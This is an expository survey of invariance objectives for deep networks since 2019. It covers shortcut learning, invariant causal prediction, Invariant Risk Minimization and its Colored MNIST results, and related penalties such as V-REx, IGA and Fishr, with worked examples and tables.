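# Invariance Objectives and the Robustness of Deep Networks Since 2019

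## Why networks fail on new data, and the idea of invariant prediction

An invariance objective is a rule for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries, so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. The aim is for the model to still work on data from a new source, such as another hospital. Statisticians developed the idea in the mid-2010s for tables of named variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) extended it to deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in modern image recognition and language processing, and many related methods followed.

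### Cows, camels and backgrounds

The usual illustration is a thought experiment from that 2019 paper. A network is trained on labeled photographs to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows happen to stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it makes few mistakes on these photographs, and an easy way to achieve that is to ignore the animal and label green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel". The network then fails on a clear photograph of a cow on a sandy beach. The training procedure worked as designed, because the background was enough to minimize error on the photographs it was given.

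The link between green and "cow" is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in some settings but weakens or reverses in others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave reliance on such correlations its common name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, and argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it. Bottou gives another example in *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*. A system for spotting people who are making a phone call also flags people who are merely near a phone, because people near phones in still photographs are usually making a call.

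Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested the cow-on-the-beach example in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by running real photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged a cow on an Alpine pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags were about water, shore and the absence of people. For another cow on a beach, its most specific tag for the animal was "mammal".

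Because three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, they also measured the effect with camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras fixed in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures from those locations and from nine new ones in the same region, with the same species. The error rate was 19.06% at the old locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture tightly around the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations.

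Newer models have the problem too, though it is harder to measure. The CounterAnimal dataset shows 45 kinds of animal against common and uncommon backgrounds, such as a polar bear on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, do decently on the common backgrounds and markedly worse on the uncommon ones. The background may not cause all of that drop, since pictures of animals in unusual places may be harder to classify for other reasons. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), a method that isolates the object from its surroundings left the gap almost unchanged for some CLIP models, at around 10% for one and 6% for another.

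### Environments, and ways of measuring failure

An *environment* is one source or condition of data collection, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Each camera-trap location is an environment. (Many papers say "domain".) Ordinary training takes no notice of environments. It pools all the examples and looks for the model f with the lowest average error,

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, n the number of examples, and the loss a number for how wrong the prediction is. The name for this is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM.

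Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a numerical version of the cow and camel example in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. Suppose 95% of the animals appear on their usual background in one environment and 70% in another. A rule based only on the background is then right 82.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two. ERM will use such a rule wherever the animal's shape is ambiguous. In a third environment, where every cow is on sand and every camel on grass, the same rule is always wrong. But the background is still informative in any new environment where more than half of the animals appear on their usual background, so a model that ignores it may do worse there.

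Invariance methods use the difference between 95% and 70%. The association between grass and "cow" changes from one environment to the other, while the association between shape and "cow" stays the same. Pooling the data hides this difference, and so does the common practice of shuffling all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Bottou's slogan for this is "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

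A network's *representation* is the set of features it computes from the input and passes to its last step, the classifier. For the cow network, these might be measures of humps, horns and greenness. An *invariant predictor* is a representation together with a classifier that is optimal on that representation in every environment. If the representation includes greenness, and shape alone leaves some pictures in doubt, then the best weight on greenness is larger in the 95% environment than in the 70% one, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If the representation leaves out greenness, the same classifier can be optimal in every environment.

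*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data from a new environment. One task in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), is to find tumours in tissue slides. A network with ordinary training scored 93.2% on new slides from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% on slides from another hospital. Training on several environments to predict well in an unseen one, as here, is called *domain generalization*.

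Such a gap can be misleading if the new environment is just harder. For example, Koh and colleagues note that heads of wheat are harder to detect in photographs of fields where the crop grows more densely. To check for this, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the test region and tested it on that region. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model that had never seen the region, so most of the gap in this case came from the shift.

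*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst, and it can be low even when the test data contains no new environments. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average stayed high because the worst group is so rare.

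The literature also sorts shifts by what changes. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the way the label depends on them stays the same. The wheat example is roughly a covariate shift, because the plant varieties, light and growing conditions differ between European and North American fields, but what counts as a head of wheat does not. In a *concept shift*, the way the label depends on the inputs changes, as when doctors revise the definition of a diagnosis and the same patient record gets a different label.

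A spurious correlation can produce either covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which features are considered. Given the whole photograph, the correct label is the same in every environment, so only the mix of photographs changes, which is a covariate shift. Given only the background, and equal numbers of the two animals, the chance that a green picture shows a cow falls from 95% to 70% between the two environments above, which is a concept shift. The search for an invariant predictor is therefore a search for features whose relationship to the label stays the same across environments.

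### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, the first method to conduct that search with a statistical guarantee. The method takes a table of named variables, one of which is the target, with rows from two or more environments. It aims to find the target's direct causes and doesn't require knowing what changed between the environments.

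1. Take a subset of the candidate variables and, in each environment, fit a linear regression that predicts the target from that subset.
2. Test whether the regressions agree, that is, whether the coefficients are the same and the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) have the same spread in every environment. Accept the subset if the test finds no significant difference.
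3. Do this for every subset, including the empty one, and report only the variables that appear in all the accepted subsets.

Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. The first fits the regression on all environments except one and checks its predictions on the environment left out. The second, which is faster but rougher, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across environments.

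An invented example shows why the last step is there. Rainfall affects a farm's harvest, and the harvest affects the farm's income. Each variable is expressed as a deviation from its average. Harvest equals rainfall plus random noise of variance 1, and income equals harvest plus more noise of variance 1. Two regions differ only in the variance of their rainfall, which is 1 in region A and 4 in region B. The target is the harvest.

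| Variables used | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Residual variance, A and B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | reject |
| rainfall | 1 × rainfall | 1 × rainfall | 1 and 1 | accept |
| income | 0.67 × income | 0.83 × income | 0.67 and 0.83 | reject |
| both | 0.5 × rainfall + 0.5 × income | 0.5 × rainfall + 0.5 × income | 0.5 and 0.5 | accept |

Two subsets pass, and rainfall is the only variable in both, so the method reports rainfall. The subset that includes income passes only because income happens to depend on harvest in the same way in both regions. That subset even predicts better than rainfall alone, but adding a third region with different grain prices would make it fail. How much the method can rule out depends on how the environments differ.

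The direct causes pass for a simple reason. Suppose the target Y arises from its direct causes by a fixed equation,

Y = β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + noise.

A change of environment may alter any of the other variables, including the causes of Y, but the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise stay the same. Regressing Y on exactly these causes therefore gives the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in every environment. If the regression includes an effect of Y, the results can change. For example, the best prediction of harvest from income depends on how much harvests vary, which can differ between environments. Leaving out a cause can also change the results, because the missing cause becomes part of the residuals and varies with the environment.

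The argument assumes that no environment acts on the target directly and that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes. The first assumption is easy to violate. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a chain structured like the farm example, where the noise in the target has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The coefficient on the true cause is 1 in both environments, but the variance of the residuals differs, so the test rejects the true cause.

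When the assumptions hold, the probability that the reported set contains no false cause is at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user picks for the test, say 5%. This is because the test rejects the true set of causes with probability at most α, and whenever it accepts that set, the intersection of the accepted sets cannot contain anything outside it. The method may still miss some or all of the causes. With a single environment it reports nothing, and Gu and colleagues note that it easily returns the empty set when the environments differ too little.

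Peters and colleagues applied the method to two real datasets. The first recorded gene activity in yeast, with unaltered samples as one environment and strains lacking a single gene as the other. After a preliminary step cut the candidate causes for each gene from thousands to ten, the method produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that further deletion experiments could check. Six were right, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The second dataset was used to study which of 13 attributes of American pupils lead to a college degree, with pupils near a four-year college as one environment and pupils far from one as the other. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, and only a pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree were significant.

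None of this carries over to photographs. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, and the network that Beery and colleagues used takes in images 299 pixels on a side, or about 268,000 numbers each. Better programming is unlikely to rescue the general case. Gu and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any non-empty invariant subset exists, for linear models and just two environments, is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly in all cases unless P = NP. (Their result concerns the worst case, and they offer a fast method that works under extra conditions.)

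A more fundamental difficulty with applying invariant causal prediction to images is that it selects from variables people have already identified as meaningful, such as rainfall or a test score, and individual pixels have no such consistent meaning. The pixel in row 40, column 60 can belong to a cow in one picture and to the sky in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels represents the animal's shape. For images, the features have to be learned along with the predictor, which is what invariant risk minimization, introduced in 2019, was designed to do.

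### Known and unknown invariances

Deep networks already contain some successful invariances. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it detects a cow on the left in much the same way as a cow on the right. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, teaches a network that a mirrored or slightly recoloured cow is still a cow. In both cases the designer knew the invariance beforehand and built it in. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) distinguish methods that start from transformations a practitioner knows to be harmless, which requires knowledge of the subject, from methods that start from data from several environments and try to find out what stays constant. They place both invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization in the second group.

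Designers can build in only the invariances they think of. Beery and colleagues trained their camera-trap network with random cropping, mirroring and colour distortion, and its error still doubled at new locations. Once someone notices that backgrounds are the problem, they can train for invariance to background too, for instance by pasting animals into other scenes. It is much harder to list in advance everything that might differ between one hospital's slides and another's. The methods that have appeared since 2019 are attractive because they aim to discover such invariances from the data, so that no one has to list them. Yet when Koh and colleagues tried invariant risk minimization and two other methods on the WILDS datasets, the methods generally did no better than ordinary training. Building in known invariances is routine and works, so why has discovering unknown ones helped deep networks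 so little?

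## Invariant risk minimization and its first results

Bottou (2019) presented invariant risk minimization (IRM) in *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, shortly before the paper with Martin Arjovsky, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz came out. The aim of IRM is to find the most accurate predictor among those that are invariant across the training environments.

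### An example with two variables

Arjovsky and colleagues argue for IRM with the chain mentioned earlier, which is small enough to solve by hand. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise of variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The task is to predict Y in two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The table shows the results of least-squares regression in each.

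| Variables used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| both | 0.09 on X₁, 0.91 on X₂ | 0.05 on X₁, 0.95 on X₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. It is also by far the least accurate, because X₂ is almost a copy of Y. The case for preferring it rests on what might happen to X₂ elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor f whose error is low even in the worst environment, including environments that nobody has seen yet. In symbols, they want to minimize

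max over all e of Rₑ(f),

where Rₑ, the risk, is the average loss in environment e. A new environment may change X₁ and X₂ in any way at all and may vary the noise in Y within limits, as long as Y still depends on X₁ in the same way. Suppose that a new environment holds X₂ at 1,000,000. A rule with a weight of 0.94 on X₂ is then off by almost a million, while the rule "predict Y = X₁" works as well as before. It is the only linear rule whose error stays bounded across all these environments. This is a severe standard, though, and someone who expects X₂ to go on tracking Y would do much better to use it.

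ERM does not find the stable rule. On the pooled data it puts a weight of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂.

Training for the worst environment, which minimizes the larger of the two errors, does no better. Any rule that uses X₂ sensibly has a larger error where σ² = 20, so the method returns the regression for that environment, which gives X₁ a weight of only 0.05. A common refinement subtracts a baseline from each environment's error so that a noisy environment does not dominate. But Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the solution is still a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. In this example, every such average gives X₁ a weight between 0.05 and 0.09.

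Another family of methods trains the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. This comes from domain adaptation, which prepares a model for a particular new environment using unlabeled data from it. Here it rules out X₁ itself, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. In fact the only weighted sum of X₁ and X₂ with equal variance in both has both weights at zero. Matching distributions can also do harm when the labels differ in frequency. Suppose that half of the examples are positive in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that is accurate in the first environment and gives the same mix of answers in the second will call half of the second environment's examples positive, so it will be wrong about at least 40% of them. (The paper puts its accuracy at no more than 20%, which looks like a slip for 60%.)

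IRM's condition is weaker. For the usual loss functions, the average of Y among inputs with the same representation must be the same in every environment. The spread of Y around that average may differ, although such a difference led invariant causal prediction to reject X₁ in this example. The frequency of each value of the representation may also differ, which distribution matching forbids.

### From the principle to IRMv1

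Write Φ for the representation, w for the classifier, and w∘Φ for the two applied in sequence. IRM is then the following problem:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier has a lower risk on Φ than w.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimization. Checking a candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in every environment, and Φ changes at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived IRMv1, an approximation that ordinary training software can handle.

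"Invariant Risk Minimization" first turns the constraint into a penalty. It adds a term λ · D to each environment's risk, where D measures how far w is from optimal in that environment. The penalty weight λ sets the importance of invariance relative to accuracy. With λ = 0, the method is ERM.

Arjovsky and colleagues use a D that measures how badly w violates the equations that the best least-squares weights must satisfy. Apart from a constant factor, it is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to w. The gradient is the slope of the error as w changes, so it is zero when w is optimal. The more obvious choice, the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, behaves badly. Take the representation (X₁, c·X₂) and a classifier with weights 1 and 0, which ignores the second feature. At c = 0 the representation no longer contains X₂ and the distance penalty is zero,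 as it should be. When c is tiny but not zero, the best classifier offsets the shrinkage with a huge weight on the second feature, about 0.91/c where σ² = 10. The distance penalty therefore rises sharply as c approaches zero and falls as c grows. The penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues use is 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other, which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

A loophole remains. Halving Φ and doubling w leaves every prediction the same but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so training could shrink the penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. Fixing w closes the loophole. It costs nothing in principle, because Φ can absorb any change to w. For linear predictors, the paper proves that w can even be the single number 1. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy that multiplies it. The result, which also works for other losses such as those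 for classification, is IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The penalty applies if multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the error in some environment, since this means the network is not optimal there.

In the two-variable example, ERM's rule has weights of 0.06 and 0.94. Its slope is +0.59 where σ² = 10, because its predictions are a little too large there, and −0.59 where σ² = 20, because they are a little too small. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM does not adjust the rule. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, so they cannot cancel. Only two linear rules have a slope of zero in both environments: "predict Y = X₁" and "always predict 0". The error term rules out the second because it is less accurate.

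The penalty weight λ has to be large, however. The errors of "predict Y = X₁" total 30 over the two environments, while those of ERM's rule total less than 2. "Predict Y = X₁" scores better than ERM's rule on the IRMv1 objective only when λ is above about 41, and the objective's minimum comes close to "predict Y = X₁" only when λ is much larger. The paper's sample code, which trains on a version of this example, weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

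Arjovsky and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the approximation. The objective is non-convex even for linear models, so training can reach different solutions depending on where it starts. And because IRMv1 compares w only with other linear classifiers, a predictor that is not truly invariant can have a penalty of zero, as happens when the representation is always zero. They expected the error term to rule out that case, but left open whether other such predictors could make both terms small. IRMv1 has still remained the standard form of the method. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies it to text classification, describes it as the version people typically use.

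### What the theory covers

Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided that the training environments are numerous and diverse enough. They assume that Y is a weighted sum of some hidden features plus independent noise, and that the input is a linear mixture of those features and others, which may be spurious. They also assume that the hidden features can be recovered from the input.

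Environments are diverse, roughly, if each additional one rules out more spurious solutions. Environments whose statistics differ in a generic way meet this condition, and the paper proves that exceptions are vanishingly rare. Two random halves of one dataset are not diverse, since they have the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable makes the parts differ, but it can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find.

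The number of environments is the harder condition. With d input dimensions and a representation that keeps r of them, the theorem requires more than

d − r + d/r

environments. For ten inputs and a representation that keeps five dimensions, that means at least eight. For images of 392 numbers, the size in the digit experiment below, a representation that keeps half of the dimensions needs more than 198. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic for this reason, and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

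The theorem covers more cases than the earlier theory of invariant causal prediction. It does not require normally distributed data, a causal graph or particular kinds of change between environments, and it allows inputs that mix causes and effects. But it covers only linear models. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that, for nonlinear models, every additional environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but they write that they were unable to state a suitable condition and prove it. IRM therefore came with no guarantee for the deep networks it was meant for.

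Their first experiment expanded the two-variable example to ten causes and ten effects of Y, with three training environments. Some versions added hidden variables that influenced all the others, or scrambled the inputs. IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject true causes along with false ones.

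### Colored MNIST

The second experiment used a neural network and became the standard demonstration of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues made a new dataset, Colored MNIST, from the handwritten digits of MNIST:

1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
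3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The digit's shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A network that uses only colour should score 85% in training and 10% in the test, while one that uses only shape can score at most 75% in both. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in percent.

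| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM performed much as expected. Its training accuracy was slightly above the 85% that colour alone can give, probably because the network memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. It came within about 6 points of the grayscale model, which was trained without colour, even though colour was never specified as the feature to ignore. IRM still relied on colour a little, since its accuracy dropped by 4 points between training and test. Arjovsky and colleagues found that its outputs were not perfectly invariant, especially where the network was most confident, and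 suspected that there were too few such examples to estimate the differences.

They also note that this dataset cannot distinguish IRM from some competing methods. The mix of digits and the frequency of the two labels are the same in every environment, so a method that matches the distribution of features within each label could in principle do equally well. That method would fail if the mix of digits changed.

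The early reception was hopeful. According to *deep learning could reveal why the world works the way it does*, MIT Technology Review's article about Bottou's keynote, the new method scored 70% with both the original and the reversed colours. The article raised the question of whether researchers might find the invariant properties of economies, to predict the effects of a universal basic income, or of the climate, to judge geoengineering proposals. It also reported Bottou's view that tests on harder problems than coloured digits would take some time.

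### Trouble with reproducing the result

Other researchers could reproduce the Colored MNIST result, but only with careful tuning. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt published on GitHub, reached more than 70% accuracy in training and more than 60% in the test after many adjustments. The outcome still depended heavily on the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

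The network behaved like ERM when the penalty weight was too small, but when the weight was too large it collapsed to giving the same output for every image, and accuracy stuck at 50% in all environments. If the output is always zero, multiplying it by another number changes nothing, so the penalty is zero and training does little to move the network away from that output. The most useful remedy was to start with no penalty and add it gradually, so that the network first learned some features by ordinary training.

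The original code does something similar, but with an abrupt jump instead of a gradual increase. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) reports that this code worked on Colored MNIST only when the jump came after about 200 to 300 steps of training. Adding batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, made the results more consistent and the jump unnecessary. With that change, IRM scored about 59% in the worst environment tested, compared with 17% for ERM.

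Two of the four inventors of IRM later confirmed how much the start of training matters. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, ran IRMv1 on the same task from random weights and got 54.0% accuracy in the test environment. Accuracy rose to 68.9% when a period of ordinary training came first, but too long a period could lower some methods' accuracy by more than 20 points. When they started networks from the correct solution, which relied only on the digit's shape, and applied the largest penalty weight in their search, training still moved them towards relying on colour. Zhang and colleagues concluded that penalties of this kind are either too strong for training to work reliably or too weak to enforce invariance.

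Tuning needs a criterion for choosing settings, but in real use the test environment is unknown, and accuracy in the training environments favours the model that uses colour. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* reports stopping training once test accuracy was acceptable, acknowledges that this is bad practice, and finds no principled alternative. The original experiment also relied on test accuracy. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, while they chose ERM's settings arbitrarily.

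This gave IRM an advantage, but it does not explain the whole result. Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 random settings for each method and a squared-error loss, and compared the full range of outcomes. IRMv1 still did far better than ERM in the test environment. However, the IRMv1 network that did best on its own objective in the training environments had a notably higher test error than always predicting zero. IRMv1 could therefore produce good networks, but there was no reliable way to identify them from the training data. Researchers have continued to use test data to choose settings on this dataset, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the standard procedure.

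In a note on the paper's web page, last updated in April 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues say that making the idea work at scale is "a thorny problem" but that it is too early to give up.

### When ordinary training should be enough

The 2019 paper ends with a dialogue between two graduate students, Eric and Irma, about when invariance is likely to help. They conclude that ERM should do well when the labels are human annotations of the input, because the relation between the whole input and the label is already invariant as long as people label consistently. They offer this as an explanation of why ERM has been so successful.

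Arjovsky et al. expect IRM to help more when the label does not come from the input, such as when the input is an X-ray image and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The relation between the two may then differ between environments. Tasks in which a model predicts one part of the input from another may have the same problem.

The students see ways for ERM to fail even with human labels. The environments may contain quite different inputs, or there may be too little data. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many different solutions fit the data perfectly, and training tends to favour simple ones. A spurious feature such as a large green area may be simpler to detect than the shape of a cow, and an invariance penalty could then help. But the penalty can do harm when the model is too simple for the task. If Y is the square of X, and X is symmetric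 around zero with a different spread in each environment, the only invariant linear rule is to predict zero, even though X determines Y completely. Eric advises lowering the penalty weight in such cases and falling back on ERM.

The students also consider the case where some predictor makes no errors in any environment. That predictor is invariant, so driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to look for it, though this may require data from very many environments.

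By this reasoning, ERM could solve the cow and camel problem that motivated the paper if it had enough varied photographs. People can name the animal from the picture, and a network that recognized every animal by its shape would gain nothing from using the grass. In Colored MNIST, however, a quarter of the labels contradict the digit, and color correlates with the final label, so color would help predict the label even for a network that recognized every digit perfectly. ERM would still use color if it had more data from the same two environments. Success on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that IRM will help with photographs that people have labeled reliably, such as those from camera traps.

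## Other invariance objectives for deep networks

IRM looks for a representation with one classifier that is optimal in every environment. Other methods hold something else constant. Most of them add a penalty to the training loss, as IRMv1 does, and minimize

Σₑ Rₑ + λ · penalty.

Invariance objectives differ in what their penalties compare between environments. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021) sort these objectives by whether the compared quantity comes from the network's features, predictions or gradients.

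### What each objective holds constant

The oldest family matches the distribution of features. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a second classifier to the network, whose job is to identify the environment from the features. Training adjusts this classifier to reduce its own loss. At the same time it adjusts the features to minimize

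label loss − λ · environment loss,

so the features become useful for the label and useless for identifying the environment. In the theory behind the method, the distance between two feature distributions is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of the environment classifier. The distance is 2 if that classifier is always right and 0 if it can only guess.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, needs no second classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compute the covariance matrix C of the network's d features in each environment and penalize

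‖C_A − C_B‖² / 4d²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries, divided by a constant. The spread of each feature and the covariance of each pair then have to agree in environments A and B. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that this may miss finer structure in the data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is more thorough. It penalizes

‖average of ψ(features) in A − average of ψ(features) in B‖²,

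where ψ expands the features into a very large set of functions of them. With a suitable ψ, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical. All three methods also have a class-conditional version, which compares cows only with cows and camels only with camels.

V-REx, or variance risk extrapolation, holds the risk constant. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimize

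Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ),

where the second term is the variance of the risks across the m training environments. On Colored MNIST, a rule that uses only colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a rule that uses only shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large β therefore favours shape, even though this raises the error in both environments.

The name comes from the reasoning behind the method. Any mixture of the two training environments gives the colour rule an error between 10% and 20%, so training for the worst mixture offers little protection. But the weights can include negative numbers and still add up to 1. Weights of 8 and −7 give the colour rule an error of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, which is its error in the test environment. The shape rule's error is 25% whatever the weights. Equal risks therefore protect against shifts in the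 same direction as the differences between the training environments, but larger.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks identify the direct causes in a linear model if the environments include three different interventions on every input variable. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, still found the theory behind V-REx lacking and proposed a slightly different penalty. V-REx also fails on the two-variable chain from the IRM paper. At any β, it selects the rule based on X₂ over the stable rule, "predict Y = X₁", because the X₂ rule's errors are both lower and more nearly equal. Krueger and colleagues report poor results on the versions of that experiment where the noise varies.

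A third family compares gradients, the directions in which each environment's data would change the network's weights. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, call their method inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA). Its penalty is

Σⱼ Varₑ(∂Rₑ/∂θⱼ),

the variance across environments of the gradient for each weight θⱼ, summed over all the weights. If it is zero, no environment pulls the network towards a pattern of its own.

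Koyama and Yamaguchi tested IGA on a version of Colored MNIST with an extra colour channel. The label usually agrees with the digit's shape when the channel is off and usually contradicts it when the channel is on, so a good predictor needs the channel. But the channel is on more often in some environments than in others, so a method that matches feature distributions across environments would remove it. IGA reached 59.4% accuracy in the worst environment, compared with 43.0% for IRM and 17.6% for ERM. A predictor that uses shape alone can guarantee only 25%. However, IGA worked only when every training step used the whole dataset, because small batches give noisy gradients that differ between environments by chance. This kept Koyama and Yamaguchi from applying it to larger datasets.

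Fishr compares the variance of the gradients within each environment. Let vₑ be the list of variances, one per weight, of the gradients from individual examples in environment e, and v their average over the m environments. The penalty is

(1/m) · Σₑ ‖vₑ − v‖².

These variances closely track the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply it rises when the weights move away from a solution. Fishr therefore favours solutions around which the loss has a similar shape in every environment. It also tends to equalize the risks, since larger losses produce larger gradients. Using settings tuned for IRM, Ramé and colleagues measured a test accuracy on Colored MNIST of 71.2% for Fishr, 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRM. For large networks, they apply the penalty only to the final classifier, which keeps the extra computation small.

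Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep IRM's condition and change how training enforces it. Each environment gets its own classifier wₑ, and the network predicts with their average,

w = (w₁ + … + wₘ)/m.

Training updates one environment's classifier at a time, in the direction that lowers the risk of the average in that environment, while the others stay fixed. The process has reached an equilibrium when no change to a single environment's classifier would lower the average's risk in that environment. Since changing one environment's classifier can turn the average into whatever classifier is best for that environment, the average at an equilibrium must already be optimal in every environment, which is the definition of an invariant predictor. The argument also covers nonlinear classifiers, which IRMv1 does not allow. It does not show that training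 will reach an equilibrium, or that it will reach the most accurate one.

### When class shares change

An example shows how much these objectives can differ. Suppose a network reduces each photograph to a single feature, which classifies the animal's shape as "cow" or "camel", and then predicts that animal with 90% confidence. Whether the feature is invariant depends on the objective and on how the environments came to differ.

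In the first case, the reading is right for 90% of cows and 90% of camels in every environment, but cows make up 50% of the animals in environment A and 90% in environment B. In the second case, people label the pictures, and their labels match 90% of "cow" readings and 90% of "camel" readings. The reading is "cow" for 50% of the pictures in A and 90% in B. The table gives the values in A and B.

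| Quantity compared | Objective | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that read "cow" | feature matching | 50% and 82%: fails | 50% and 90%: fails |
| Cows that read "cow" | class-conditional matching | 90% and 90%: passes | 90% and 99%: fails |
| Cows among "cow" readings | IRM, IRM games | 90% and 99%: fails | 90% and 90%: passes |
| Errors | V-REx | 10% and 10%: passes | 10% and 10%: passes |
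| Gradient for the network's overall lean towards "cow" | IGA | 0 and −0.14: fails | 0 and 0: passes |

Feature matching fails in both cases, although the reading is a sound basis for prediction in each. IRM's condition fails in the first case because the best classifier differs between the two environments. Of the animals with a "camel" reading, 10% are cows in A, but half are cows in B, where camels are rare. V-REx's condition holds in both cases only because the reading is equally accurate for cows and camels. If it were right for 95% of cows and 85% of camels, the error rates in the first case would be 10% in A and 6% in B, and V-REx would penalize the difference.

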